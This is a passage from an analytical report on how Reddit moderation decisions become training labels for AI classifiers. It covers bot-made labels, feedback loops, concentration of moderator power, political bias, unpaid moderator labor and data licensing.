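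Having several moderators vote on each comment can reduce inconsistency. If each is wrong 11% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be wrong about 3.5% of the time. But this needs at least two decisions for every comment and a third to break ties, which is a lot of extra work for volunteers with a backlog.

Koshy and colleagues designed Venire to avoid most of the work of panel review by choosing which cases go to a panel. Venire adds a voting system to Reddit's moderation queue. Its model, a version of BERT, uses a comment and a moderator's identity to predict that moderator's decision. Venire runs the model for every moderator on the team and recommends a panel if the predicted votes are split. Panel members can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own. Because the model learns each moderator's habits separately, it can train on ordinary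 logs that have only one decision per comment.

The researchers first simulated this on a public dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. Sending just over 30% of the comments to a panel gave decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. They then tested a setting closer to real moderation, in which paid online workers applied r/changemyview's rule against rudeness and hostility. The training set was much smaller (3,280 comments) and, like a moderation log, had only one label per comment. This time, about 60% of the comments had to go to a panel to get nearly the full benefit.

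The method that improved consistency most looked for cases where the first person's decision differed from the majority that the model predicted, rather than for comments likely to divide the team. When a team is evenly split, an extra vote is close to a coin toss, so a panel reveals the disagreement but does little to make the outcome more predictable. Developers can therefore use more votes to correct a moderator's mistake, but not to get a reliable yes or no for a comment that really divides moderators.

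In the second test, the model was only 62% accurate at identifying whether the workers would largely agree about a comment. The workers' own predictions were about as accurate.

Six moderators later tried Venire on a copy of r/changemyview's queue, using a model trained on the subreddit's real log. They mostly liked it, particularly as a way to learn an unfamiliar community's standards, but the researchers have not tested it in a live community. If teams adopted it, their panels would produce several independent decisions about the same comment, which logs rarely contain. Those comments would be more contentious than average, so the panels' rate of disagreement would not apply to the rest of the subreddit.

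The moderators' independence would also depend on how they used the forecasts. Several said they made up their own minds first and used the model mainly to decide whether to start a panel. But one said that when they were unsure and the model was confident, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts." The researchers warn that moderators might all defer to the same forecast without sharing their own opinions. Their agreement would then look like evidence that the decision was right, even though it came from a single forecast.

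### How bot decisions become human labels

If a moderator accepts a model's recommendation, the log shows only a decision under the moderator's name. Reasons can be recorded the same way. Reddit introduced AI-suggested removal reasons in March 2026 (PiunikaWeb, 2026), so a stated reason may now be a suggestion that the moderator accepted with a click.

Even fully automatic decisions can be hard to identify. Alipour and colleagues had the moderation logs but still had to find bots by looking for account names containing "auto", "bot" or "modlogs". They would have counted a bot with an ordinary name as a human.

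Bots also make a dataset seem to contain more human judgments, and more consistent ones, than it does. A keyword filter applies a decision that a moderator made once, perhaps years ago, and Horne points out that this moderator may since have left the subreddit. If the filter removes 5,000 comments, the dataset gains 5,000 labels that all reflect that moderator's opinion about a single word.

This becomes a feedback problem when developers train a model on these labels and then use it to moderate. Its decisions enter the next set of records, and the next model learns from them. Suppose each new model repeats the wrong removals in its training data and wrongly removes another 2% of harmless comments. Moderators review a share r of these wrong removals and restore every comment they review. If w is the share of harmless comments that the record still marks as removed, then

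next w = (w + 0.02) × (1 − r)

Starting with no wrong removals, this gives:

| Share of wrong removals reviewed | w after one model | w after five models | w in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 18% |
| None | 2.0% | 10.0% | Keeps rising |

The numbers are invented, and real models don't copy their training data this neatly. But the example shows why it matters that people reverse bots' decisions. Each reversal keeps a mistake out of the next model's training data, so the same 2% error rate does far more damage when fewer people are checking.

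The usual tests could overstate how often a model agrees with human moderators, because some of the test labels may be the model's own earlier decisions. Suppose a model agrees with human decisions 75% of the time, and 44% of the test labels are its own earlier decisions, which it repeats exactly. (Bots took 44% of the actions in Alipour and colleagues' logs.) Its score will be 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.75, or 86%. As the model makes more of the moderation decisions, its score will rise even if it agrees with humans no more often.

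Alipour and colleagues' data can't show whether language models have already had this effect on Reddit, because the team discarded all actions after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, to avoid such influences. The question is more pressing now that Reddit has Rules Hub, a language-model tool for enforcing subreddit rules. Reddit tested it for several months in more than 700 communities before opening it to all new ones in August 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs*). Horne reports that a wider release will follow later in the year.

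Reddit also plans to replace the parts of AutoModerator that enforce rules. The Next Web (2026) reports that AutoModerator's other functions will remain, and that Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

A team's settings affect what its labels mean. If Rules Hub removes a comment automatically, the label is a language model's reading of the rule. If it sends the comment to the queue, a person decides, but the model has already singled out the comment and the person may be inclined to agree. The Next Web cites research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time, though this figure isn't specific to moderators.

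A developer who has a subreddit's old keyword list can rerun it and discard the removals that match. A language model that judges the intent of a rule has no such list, and its decisions may look much like a person's. To identify the human judgments, a developer would need a record of what the model recommended and who made the final decision.

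## Who holds the power to decide

A dataset of human moderation decisions can reflect the judgment of very few people. On Reddit, a small team decides what a community of thousands or millions may read, and the members usually did not choose that team.

### How moderators gain and keep authority

The user who creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and can invite others. Reddit lists each subreddit's moderators in order of seniority, and a moderator with full permissions can remove anyone lower on the list but nobody higher. The founder of the invented baking subreddit could therefore dismiss the rest of the team, who would have no power to remove the founder. Members have no formal vote on who moderates. In 2023, moderators worried that users might get the power to vote them out. The Verge's *Reddit is trying to calm moderator fears* reported that a Reddit employee told them no such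 tool existed or was on the company's roadmap, and that only Reddit's staff can remove a top moderator.

Schneider (2022), in *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life*, uses the term "implicit feudalism" for software that gives a community's founders and the people they appoint nearly all the power by default. A community that wants elections or term limits has to improvise them.

Moderators often stay a long time. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, reconstructed who had moderated the 10,000 largest subreddits by combining current moderator lists with archived copies going back to 2010. The average detectable term was over four years.

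They also found that some teams advertise publicly for new members, in their own subreddit or in one for recruiting moderators, and a few hold elections. Others invite people privately, which is more common in small communities. Large teams prefer experienced moderators. Among people who joined teams of more than 100 moderators, 94% had moderated for at least two years. In teams of fewer than ten, 74% of recruits had never moderated before. A developer who collects removals only from very large subreddits may therefore get labels from people who learned to moderate in some of the same places.

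A dispute on r/Art in late 2025 shows how much one moderator can do. An artist told an interested user that prints were available. A moderator judged this to be banned self-promotion, removed the artist's entire posting history, and banned the artist permanently. According to *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*, one moderator then removed all the others, Reddit stepped in, and a new team reversed bans. In a dataset of removals, each of the artist's old posts would have counted as an example of unacceptable content, although the moderator had objected to a single remark.

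English Wikipedia gives its members more say. An editor can apply to become an administrator through a public discussion, lasting about a week, in which other editors support or oppose the application. Since 2024, candidates have also been able to stand in secret-ballot elections. Editors can petition to recall an administrator, who then has to win their support again or lose the position. These procedures matter most for deletions and blocks, because almost anyone can revert an edit.

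### When the platform replaces the moderators

Moderators' authority on Reddit ultimately depends on the company. Social Media Collective's *What Just Happened on Reddit?* (2015), written after an earlier protest, describes the traditional bargain in which Reddit relied on volunteers to maintain its conversations and gave them substantial autonomy in return.

Reddit showed the limits of moderators' autonomy in 2023, when it began charging some outside apps for access to its data. Many moderators relied on tools outside Reddit's official app to deal with spam and hateful content. Nearly 9,000 subreddits closed in protest, Fortune (2023) reported. Reddit threatened to remove moderators who kept their communities closed, and in July it carried out the threat. Tech Newsday's *Reddit takes control of large subreddits in crackdown on API protests* (2023) lists r/malefashionadvice, r/homeautomation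 and r/ShittyLifeProTips among the communities where a Reddit-run account took over. One former r/malefashionadvice moderator said the team had expected the takeover for days, according to Techdirt's *Reddit Kicks Out Protesting Mods*.

Reddit later made the protest harder to repeat. Knobloch explains in *Reaction to protests* that moderators now have to ask a Reddit employee before they can switch a subreddit from public to private.

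Anyone who trains a model on data from such a subreddit should know when its team changed. The community's name stays the same, so a dataset that records only the name will combine the decisions of two teams. If the second team is more lenient, similar comments may have opposite labels, with nothing in the data to explain the difference.

### Oligarchy and Reddit's cap

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that democratic organizations tend to come under the control of a small group as they grow. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this "iron law of oligarchy" on 683 wikis. They found that leadership became more oligarchic as the number of contributors grew, even though wikis let almost anyone edit. This association doesn't prove that growth caused the concentration.

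On Reddit, one person can also hold power in many communities. Users call people who moderate many large communities "powermods". Reddit's first limit on how many communities one person could moderate applied only to its default subreddits, those shown automatically to new visitors. The Daily Dot reported at the time that thousands of users each moderated more than three subreddits, and some as many as 200, most of which the limit did not cover.

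In September 2025 Reddit announced a broader rule that one person may moderate at most five communities with more than 100,000 weekly visitors each. The limit was due to start on March 31, 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025). Some affected moderators could move into advisory roles from January. TechBriefly (2025) reported that Reddit estimated the limit would affect about 0.1% of active moderators.

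That percentage counts people, not the decisions they control. If Reddit had 50,000 active moderators, 0.1% would be 50 people. Each would have to moderate at least six large communities to exceed the limit, so together they would hold at least 300 positions. The number of positions doesn't measure how many comments they removed, because some listed moderators do little or no moderating.

The cap also doesn't limit how concentrated decisions are within a community. A moderator can make nine-tenths of the decisions in one enormous subreddit and still comply. And the cap can't change old datasets, including the removals from 2016 and 2017 that researchers still use.

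### How many judgments are in a million labels

Suppose a developer has a million approvals and removals by 500 moderators and wants to know how moderators in general treat a certain kind of comment. It matters who made each decision if some moderators are personally stricter than others, because a thousand decisions by one strict moderator mostly add evidence about that moderator.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent decisions that would give an equally precise estimate. In a simple model, it is

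effective labels = 1 / (ρ × Σ pᵢ² + (1 − ρ) / n)

Here n is the number of labels and pᵢ is the share of them that moderator i made. The correlation ρ measures how similar two decisions by the same moderator tend to be, beyond what the comments explain. The first term in the brackets comes from moderators' personal standards, and the second from chance.

Take ρ to be 0.05, a small amount of personal strictness or leniency. The results for a million labels are:

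| How 500 moderators share the work | Σ pᵢ² | Equivalent number of equally active moderators | Effective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.002 | 500 | about 9,900 |
| Ten people make half the decisions | 0.0255 | 39 | about 780 |
| One person makes half the decisions | 0.2505 | 4 | about 80 |

In the second and third rows, the remaining moderators share the other half equally. The third column is 1 / Σ pᵢ².

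The middle row has the same million labels and 500 moderators as the first, but less than a tenth of the effective sample size. If moderators remove about half of the comments, treating the labels as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. With 780 effective labels, the margin is about 3.5 points.

Collecting more labels from the same moderators hardly helps. Ten million labels, divided among them in the same way, would raise the effective sample size in the middle row by less than one. To learn more about moderators in general, the developer needs decisions from more moderators.

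The numbers are invented, and the right value of ρ will vary with the rule. Moderators probably disagree less about overlong titles than about sarcasm. The effective sample size also depends on what the developer wants to learn. A million labels may be plenty for imitating the ten busiest moderators, since the labels cover those moderators' decisions on many kinds of comments.

Moderation teams share the work unevenly. Weld and colleagues note that many include people who take no part in day-to-day moderation, so a long moderator list is weak evidence that many people contributed to the labels. Using the last action as ground truth can concentrate power further, because senior moderators more often have the final word in a dispute.

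### Political bias

A moderation team's small size matters more if its members share a political outlook and let it affect their decisions. In *Politically Biased Moderation Drives Echo Chamber Formation*, Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) found that Reddit's volunteer moderators were more likely to remove comments by people whose politics opposed their own.

A gap like this could arise in several ways. Moderators may judge the same insult more harshly when it comes from an opponent. Readers may report the political minority more often, so moderators see more of its comments. Downvotes could also contribute, since bots in many subreddits remove comments by users with low karma. To isolate the moderators' own bias, a researcher has to compare comments that broke the rules to the same degree and had the same chance of review.

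Whatever the cause of the gap, a model trained on the removals would tend to give higher scores to phrases typical of the side that has more comments removed, even if the training data didn't label anyone's politics.

A possible example comes from the phrase scores that Kim and colleagues extracted from removals, where the name "Trump" averaged 0.79 across subreddits, compared with 0.58 in r/politics and 1.00 in r/Games. An uninformative word should score about 0.5, because their training data contained equal numbers of removed and retained comments. Their method also grouped "trump is a racist" with phrases like "you are an idiot", because the phrases' scores rose and fell together across subreddits.

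These scores don't show which side the moderators favored. A games forum may remove both praise and criticism of a politician as off topic. But a developer who used the scores to filter text for a general model would still mark down political speech, including statements that r/politics might allow.

### Removing criticism of moderators

Moderators have an obvious personal interest in comments about themselves. Two findings on how they treat such comments seem to conflict.

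In 16% of the subreddits that Kim and colleagues studied, moderators had removed more than 90% of comments containing the word "mod". In 34%, they had removed more than 80%. Weld and colleagues found that the average community removed 102 posts or comments that did not mention its moderators for every one that did. They concluded that it is extremely rare for moderators to remove content that mentions them.

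The two studies measured different probabilities. Kim and colleagues measured what share of comments that mention moderators were removed, which is P(removed | mentions moderators). Weld and colleagues measured what share of removals mention moderators, which is P(mentions moderators | removed). The second can be tiny even when the first is large, because few people write about moderators.

The way Kim and colleagues built their dataset also inflates their percentages. Half of their comments had been removed, but they estimate that moderators naturally remove only about 5%. If 90% of the "mod" comments in a balanced dataset were removed, such comments are nine times as common among removals as among retained comments. At a 5% removal rate, the odds that a "mod" comment is removed are therefore

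9 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47

which is a probability of about 32%. The 80% figure becomes about 17%. These are much lower than the published percentages, but still well above 5%.

An invented subreddit with 103,000 comments can satisfy both findings:

| | Removed | Still up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions moderators | 50 | 106 | 156 |
| Does not mention moderators | 5,100 | 97,744 | 102,844 |
| Total | 5,150 | 97,850 | 103,000 |

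For every removed comment that mentions moderators, there are 102 that do not, as in Weld and colleagues' average community. But the moderators removed 50 of the 156 comments about themselves (32%), compared with 5% of the others. If a researcher built a balanced sample from all 5,150 removed comments and 5,150 randomly chosen retained ones, only five or six of the retained comments would mention moderators. About 90% of the comments mentioning moderators in that sample would therefore be removals, as in Kim and colleagues' strictest subreddits.

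Comments about moderators are rare overall. Charts by Weld and colleagues put them at very roughly one to four per thousand posts and comments, depending on community size. The ratio of 102 to 1 means that they make up almost ten per thousand removals. So the data behind the "extremely rare" conclusion also suggest that moderators are more likely to remove comments about themselves than other comments. This comparison is rough because the charts cover 2020 and 2021, while the removals are from 2017 and 2018.

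The samples also differ. Weld and colleagues collected 263,657 removed items from 100 randomly chosen subreddits. Kim and colleagues used removals from 2016 and 2017 in some of the largest subreddits, and their most striking figure describes only the strictest sixth of those subreddits. "Mod" can also mean a video game modification, and a count of the word alone would include this use. Weld and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize it in their main analysis.

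Park and colleagues' estimate that moderators removed about 26% of comments abusing or criticizing them gives the adjusted figures some independent support.

None of this shows how many removals were self-serving. Many subreddits require complaints to go through private messages, and a comment that calls a moderator a Nazi would break a rule against personal attacks whoever the target was. The public logs that Samory studied show that moderators also approve some criticism.

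A classifier may not learn these distinctions. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that included the word "mod" without blaming or criticizing moderators. Of 60 classifiers, each trained on one subreddit, 16 predicted that moderators would remove all 50. A filter that used one of these classifiers could hide a comment as harmless as "You can ask a mod." The researchers suggest that people often mention moderators sarcastically, so the classifiers may have learned to treat every mention as an attack. The artificial comments may also have sounded unnatural.

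### The case for local control

Moderators who belong to a community may know things that outsiders do not. A historian on r/AskHistorians can spot a confident but unfounded answer, and a regular in the baking subreddit may recognize "you muppet" as a running joke. *The Federalists of the Internet?*, a law review article on what other platforms could learn from Reddit, compares centralized moderation to a strong national government. Centralized moderation offers consistency across the platform but relies on one set of policymakers. Many small teams can reach different decisions that are each right for their own community.

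Having a few people make most of the decisions isn't always a defect. If a specialist makes most of the decisions on a technical subject, adding labels from people who know less about it could make the dataset more representative but less accurate. The developer of a medical filter, for example, might prefer labels from ten doctors to labels from a thousand randomly chosen users.

Moderators also have reasons to consider what members think, since members can complain, stop posting, or leave. Weld and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.89 million posts and comments from January 2020 to June 2021 in which people discussed their own community's moderators. About 40% were negative, 51% neutral and 9% positive. People who are satisfied with moderation have little reason to mention it, so these percentages may not represent the opinions of all members. The model also misclassified about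 a quarter of a test set.

In communities with fewer than ten posts and comments a day, the share of discussion about moderators that was positive was about six times as large as in those with more than 10,000. Discussion was also more positive where moderators had less to do. Communities with fewer than five posts and comments per moderator per day had about as much praise as criticism, which is unusual on Reddit.

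Stricter moderation was associated with less negative discussion of moderators in news communities, but more negative discussion in other communities. In news communities, 48% of the discussion about moderators was negative where they removed no more than 1% of content, compared with 39% where they removed between 2% and 3%. In other communities, the negative share was 26% at the lower removal rate and 33% at the higher one. The researchers adjusted for differences such as size and topic, but other factors could still explain the results.

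Who joined the team mattered too. When new moderators had already been active in the community, stayed active in it, and took part in other communities, the share of positive discussion rose by 2.5 percentage points after they joined. When new moderators did none of these things, it fell by half a point. This supports the argument for local moderators, although communities may simply like people they already know.

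Such measures could make teams that remove complaints look better than they are, because the main analysis relied on public discussion. Weld and colleagues judged that including removed comments would not have changed their results much. That is plausible for the average community, but less so for one where a third of the comments about moderators are removed.

Members' strongest protection is the freedom to leave, since anyone can start a rival subreddit. But the old one keeps its name, its archive and most of its readers, so leaving works best when many people go at once. Departures also change the data. If the bakers who enjoy teasing move elsewhere, the original subreddit will have fewer jokes to remove and fewer members who object when a moderator removes one. Its later records will show fewer disputes, even if nobody has changed their mind about teasing.

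## Unpaid work and its effect on the labels

The few people who make most of a subreddit's decisions are unpaid. How many comments they review, and how carefully, depends on how much time they can spare and how long they are willing to continue.

### What the work would cost

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimated how much time Reddit's moderators spend moderating. The researchers collected private moderation logs from 126 subreddits, covering more than 800,000 actions by over 900 human moderators. The logs show when a moderator finished an action but not when they began it, so the researchers estimated each action's duration as the time since the moderator's previous action. If that gap was longer than 60 seconds, they assumed the moderator had been doing something else and used that moderator's median time for the same type of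 action.

They then extended the results to the rest of Reddit. They counted 21,522 active moderators, meaning people who had recently posted at least one comment bearing a moderator's badge, and predicted each one's daily moderation time from public activity. The total was 466 hours a day in 2020, or about 78 seconds per moderator. For a comparable wage, they used the median rate that US content moderators advertised on the freelancing site UpWork, $20 an hour:

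466 hours × 365 days × $20 ≈ $3.4 million a year

Volunteer moderators' work on Reddit was worth about 3% of the company's revenue in 2019. At the median rate in the Philippines, $6 an hour, the same work would cost $1 million.

The researchers call the hours a minimum because the logs leave out a lot of work, such as answering private messages, arguing about cases on Discord or Slack, and writing bots. The 60-second rule probably also undercounts the time spent on some of the hardest decisions. A moderator who reads a thread for ten minutes before removing one comment gets credit only for the time a typical removal takes.

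The figure of 466 hours is an estimate from a non-random sample, so it isn't a strict lower limit. A second method gave a range of 359 to 611 hours. The dollar figure is even less reliable as a lower limit because it also depends on the wage.

In the same logs, the moderators in the sample worked a combined 1,023 minutes a day and took about 7,000 actions, so an action took an average of about 9 seconds and would have cost about 5 cents at $20 an hour. Some of those actions were trivial, and the true time is longer for the reasons above. Still, these records are attractive to developers who would otherwise have to pay for every label.

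### Work that leaves no label

In their other study of these logs, which classed approvals as invisible work, Li and colleagues write that comment removal may account for as little as 2% of human labor. That figure is a percentage of logged actions, not hours, and comes from the subreddit with the lowest share. Across all 126 subreddits, removals of comments and posts together made up 2% to 94% of human moderators' logged actions.

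Adding up the actions in all the subreddits gives a more typical picture:

| What human moderators did | Actions per day | What a developer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed comments | 1,477 | A "removed" label |
| Removed posts | 821 | A "removed" label |
| Approved comments and posts | 2,176 | An "approved" label, but only with access to the log |
| Ignored further reports | 334 | A sign of approval, again only in the log |
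| Added or changed post labels, such as topic tags | 837 | A category, which is usually not a judgment of quality |
| Badged, pinned or locked something | 822 | Little about whether the text was acceptable |
| Banned or muted users, or reversed this | 244 | Something about the person, but not which text caused it |

Comment removals were therefore about a fifth of the human actions, and approvals were nearly a third.

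Teams save time by leaving removals to bots, which made 76% of the removals in these subreddits but only 9% of the approvals. A classifier trained to tell removed items from approved ones would largely learn to tell bots' decisions from people's.

Some of the most useful moderation leaves no label. Suppose a moderator writes privately to a user who commented "Just buy a loaf, you muppet", and the user edits the comment to recommend a bakery. The moderator removes nothing, and the insult may never reach a dataset. A team that is good at preventing trouble will produce fewer examples of it than a team that only removes comments afterward.

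Moderators also spend their time unevenly across types of content. Human moderators averaged 0.5 actions per post but 0.06 per comment, so a post is much more likely than a comment to have a human decision behind it. In one subreddit, however, AutoModerator took 0.90 removal actions per comment submitted, and people then checked the hidden comments by hand. That team's log would be unusually complete, but few volunteers could keep up with that workload.

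### When there isn't enough time

A backlog can cause errors in both directions. Suppose the baking subreddit's moderators have half an hour a day between them and 200 items in the queue. They can just finish if they spend 9 seconds on each item. But suppose ten of the items are recipes that a chatbot may have written, and checking each one takes two minutes. Those checks take 20 minutes, which leaves 10 minutes, enough for about 67 of the other 190 items.

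Moderators make no decision on the other 123 items, but a dataset will still label them. Items that readers reported stay visible, so they will count as acceptable, while items that AutoModerator hid stay hidden and will count as removed.

The first effect fits the correlation Park, Seering and Bernstein found between the number of moderators and violations left up. The second follows from how the queue works, but they did not measure it.

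The time of day a comment is posted could plausibly affect its label too, although this has not been measured. If most of the baking subreddit's moderators live in North America, a rude comment posted during their night may stay up until morning. A researcher who checks which comments are still visible after an hour may therefore mislabel it, but waiting a week would avoid this error.

### Fatigue and quitting

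*Needling Through the Threads* (2025) reports that a few moderators in large volunteer communities may have to perform thousands of actions a day, and it links reviewing so much material to burnout. This probably affects their decisions, but the direction isn't obvious. A tired moderator might approve all borderline content to clear the queue, or remove it on sight.

*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) suggests that doing more moderation may make moderators more biased about the content they see, though its data showed that human moderators' removals were generally fair. A researcher with access to logs could test the idea by comparing how a moderator treats similar comments at the start and end of a long session.

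Experience may also change what moderators find shocking. In *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025), an interview study of teenage Discord moderators, one participant remembered being upset by some content and talking to a colleague three or four years younger, who reacted much more mildly. If that colleague had become used to such material, they might also leave more of it up. But one anecdote can't establish this, and the study didn't compare the two teenagers' decisions.

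The most common difficulty in those interviews was finding enough time and energy, followed by harmful content. In *Why Do Volunteer Content Moderators Quit?*, Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had moderated subreddits and Facebook groups, and similarly found that their distress came from struggles with other moderators, harmful behavior by team leaders, and too little time. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that lack of time and struggles with other moderators were also the two main reasons for quitting.

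If the people who leave are those who clash with the rest of their team, the remaining moderators will probably agree more often. A developer who sees fewer disputes in the logs might conclude that the labels have become more accurate, when the team has only become more alike. The survey covered why people quit, not how the remaining moderators decided afterward, so this effect is also only plausible.

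Wikipedia has a different staffing problem. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou et al., 2026) studied administrators on 284 language editions. Since 2018, the number of administrators has risen on more than half of all editions but fallen on almost two-thirds of the most active ones. The researchers, who work for the Wikimedia Foundation, attribute the decline to weak recruitment. Many editors who would qualify know little about the role or don't want it, and the selection process is stressful. Administrators are not leaving unusually fast, and those who remain are highly motivated.

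Fewer administrators could mean slower deletions and blocks. Reverts should slow less, because ordinary editors make them too. Both effects would vary by language, since each edition recruits its own volunteers.

Reddit's labels also vary by language. In Ye and colleagues' data, moderators removed a much smaller share of comments in the French subreddits than in the English ones. The cause wasn't measured. French speakers may have behaved better, or their moderators may have reviewed less or been more lenient. A classifier trained on the two groups together would learn the gap as a difference between the comments, even if it came from the moderation.

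### Deciding whether a person wrote it

Since late 2022, moderators have had the new and slow task of judging whether a person wrote a post. Gilbert (2026), a researcher and r/AskHistorians moderator, describes this from experience in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. The subreddit requires detailed, well-founded answers, so its moderators already spent their time judging whether an answer showed expertise.

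Gilbert cites an estimate that about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia is AI-generated, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and gives volunteer moderation as one reason for the difference. The estimate covers whole sites, which differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to moderators.

Gilbert writes that the r/AskHistorians team has sometimes banned real people it took for bots and accused people of using AI when they hadn't. The subreddit allows some uses of AI and has an appeals process, but some of the people it wrongly accused have stopped taking part. Other users make accusations too, including one against a famous historian who had contributed for years. According to Gilbert, people learning English and people with disabilities are often among the accused.

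A model trained on wrong removals of this kind could learn that a careful answer in slightly formal English is unacceptable. If these mistakes affect people who learned English as a second language more often, the model could learn to rate their style lower. Gilbert's account is good evidence that the mistakes happen, but it includes no error rate and no test of a model trained on the decisions.

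A removal that correctly applies the subreddit's rules can also be a misleading label for quality. Moderators may remove a chatbot's accurate, clearly written answer about medieval bread because the subreddit exists for people to share what they know. They also remove every public accusation that somebody used AI, so a comment such as "This is ChatGPT" is removed even if the accuser was correct.

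Labels from before and after ChatGPT's release thus partly answer different questions, even where the team and the written rules have stayed the same.

### Who earns money from the data

Google pays Reddit $60 million a year under a 2024 licensing agreement that lets it train its models on Reddit's content. The figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarized in StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026), that Reddit's executives were reconsidering the deal in July. They object that Google's AI summaries answer people's questions on the search page, so fewer people click through to Reddit. Bell's *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (2026) reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, made a similar complaint that month.

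Reddit also sells data to OpenAI, as Gilbert points out. The two companies announced their agreement in May 2024 without giving a price.

Reddit's accounts don't show exactly how much it earns from licensing because they include this income in "other revenue", which also covers premium subscriptions, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In the third quarter of 2026, other revenue was $48 million of Reddit's $895 million total (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Subtracting advertising revenue from total revenue over the latest four quarters leaves about $166 million in other revenue, or 5% of the total.

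Reddit's moderators are paid nothing from its licensing business or its much larger advertising business. Google's reported payment of $60 million is almost 18 times the $3.4 million that Li, Hecht and Chancellor calculated for a year of moderation. Google is paying mainly for what Reddit's users wrote, so the payment doesn't measure the value of moderation. The labor estimate is for 2020 and leaves out a lot of work.

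Dividing the $60 million equally among the 21,522 moderators who were active in 2020 would give each about $2,800 a year. A split based on time spent moderating would give most of it to a small group, because the busiest tenth of moderators in the study's sample did 68% of the work, while the median moderator spent 10 seconds a day on it.

The reported terms of the Google deal cover Reddit's content but don't mention removals or moderation logs. If Google receives only posts that are still up, moderators' decisions affect its models mainly by keeping removed posts out of the training data. Licensing may also become more important as other ways of getting Reddit's data are closed off. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit planned to begin testing a login-only version of the site in late 2026, partly to stop AI companies from scraping it.

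### What happens when moderators stop

Strikes and protests are the closest thing to an experiment on how much a site depends on its volunteers, and Reddit's moderators have held two large protests. In 2015 they blocked much of the site's public web traffic by making thousands of subreddits inaccessible, in protest against poor tools and a lack of support from the company. In 2023 they closed subreddits again to protest against charges for data access, and Reddit later took over some of those that stayed closed.

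These protests show that moderators could shut down a large part of the site, but not what would happen if they left it open and stopped moderating, because closing a subreddit stops the posts along with the moderation. The number of closed subreddits measures participation in the protests, and can't be used to calculate how many insults or advertisements would have stayed up without moderation.

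The 2023 strike on Stack Exchange came closer to such a test, because the sites stayed open. That June, many moderators and other active volunteers stopped working after the company restricted moderators' power to remove answers they suspected were AI-written. The company argued that moderators were wrongly accusing too many people. They feared that plausible but false answers would flood the sites. The strike ended in August after negotiations.

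When moderators protest by closing a subreddit, they leave a gap in the training data that a developer can see. If they instead strike on a site that stays open, people keep posting while fewer volunteers check the posts. Bad answers from those weeks may look like answers the community accepted, and a dataset that records only which posts stayed up will not show why they did.

A researcher could estimate the effect on Stack Exchange by asking experienced moderators to judge a random sample of surviving answers from before, during and after the strike. Counting deletions alone wouldn't be enough, because a fall could mean that people had stopped checking answers, that the new policy allowed more answers to stay, or that users were posting less. Moderators who returned in August may also have deleted some of the bad answers late, which would hide part of the effect from anyone using a later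 copy of the site.

Reddit still depends on free labor when it replaces one team of volunteer moderators with another. The outcome on Reddit is sometimes taken as proof that the company can do without any individual moderator, and that may be true. Li and colleagues thought Reddit was unlikely to replace all its volunteers with paid staff, because volunteers know their communities so well. Reddit itself lists its reliance on them among the risks to its business.

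### Whether the arrangement is fair

Li and colleagues argue that volunteers subsidize profitable companies and have little say in how those companies use their work. Free labor may also replace paid labor and so reduce the share of business income that goes to wages. The dispute predates Reddit, as America Online's volunteer moderators filed a class-action lawsuit in 1999 over how the company managed them.

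J. Nathan Matias uses a different term, "civic labor", which *AppealMod* (2023) cites in its account of moderators' work. The term compares moderators to people who help run a local association. In Matias's view, moderators have to justify their role to the company, to members of their community and to one another, and these groups may want different things. Seeing the work as civic explains why a moderator might care more about having a vote on Reddit's policies than about receiving $20 an hour, though it doesn't settle whether the company should pay for the work.

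Many volunteers moderate for reasons unrelated to Reddit's revenue. Gilbert calls the work stressful and "profoundly un-fun" but says moderators do it because online communities matter. Wikipedia's administrators also work for free, and Wikipedia has no shareholders. On this view, moderation is a contribution to a community, and paying moderators would wrongly treat it as a job.

That is a good answer to the claim that all unpaid moderation is exploitation, but it is a weaker defense of selling the results, because people who agreed to moderate a community may not have agreed to train a model. Someone can be happy to keep a history forum accurate for its readers and still object when the company licenses the forum's content to an AI developer. The objection is especially easy to understand on r/AskHistorians, where the buyers make the kind of product that now takes up so much of the moderators'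 time.

Li, Hecht and Chancellor invited the moderation teams of 400 randomly chosen subreddits to share their logs, and 36 agreed. Several moderators contacted the researchers to confirm that nobody outside the research team would have access. Some of the other teams may have missed the message, so the 9% acceptance rate doesn't measure how many approve of sharing. But if developers used only logs from teams that explicitly consented, their datasets would probably be much smaller, and those teams might differ from the rest.

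Consent is also complicated because a log concerns more than one person. One moderator may want to share it while a colleague fears harassment from people whose comments they removed. Those commenters might have their own objections, and moderators can't consent for them.

Li and colleagues discuss several remedies that don't involve a wage. Moderators could ask Reddit to match the hours they spend moderating with hours spent improving their tools. They could also demand a say in site-wide policies and in how they and the company divide responsibilities. Governments could tax companies according to how much volunteer work they use, or fund independent auditors to measure it. Volunteers and the public could jointly withdraw their data by leaving a site or moving to a competitor.

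Each of these has a representation problem. A small share of moderators do most of the work and so have the most bargaining power, but they may not want the same things as the other moderators. The members who write the posts also have an interest.

### Whether payment would improve the labels

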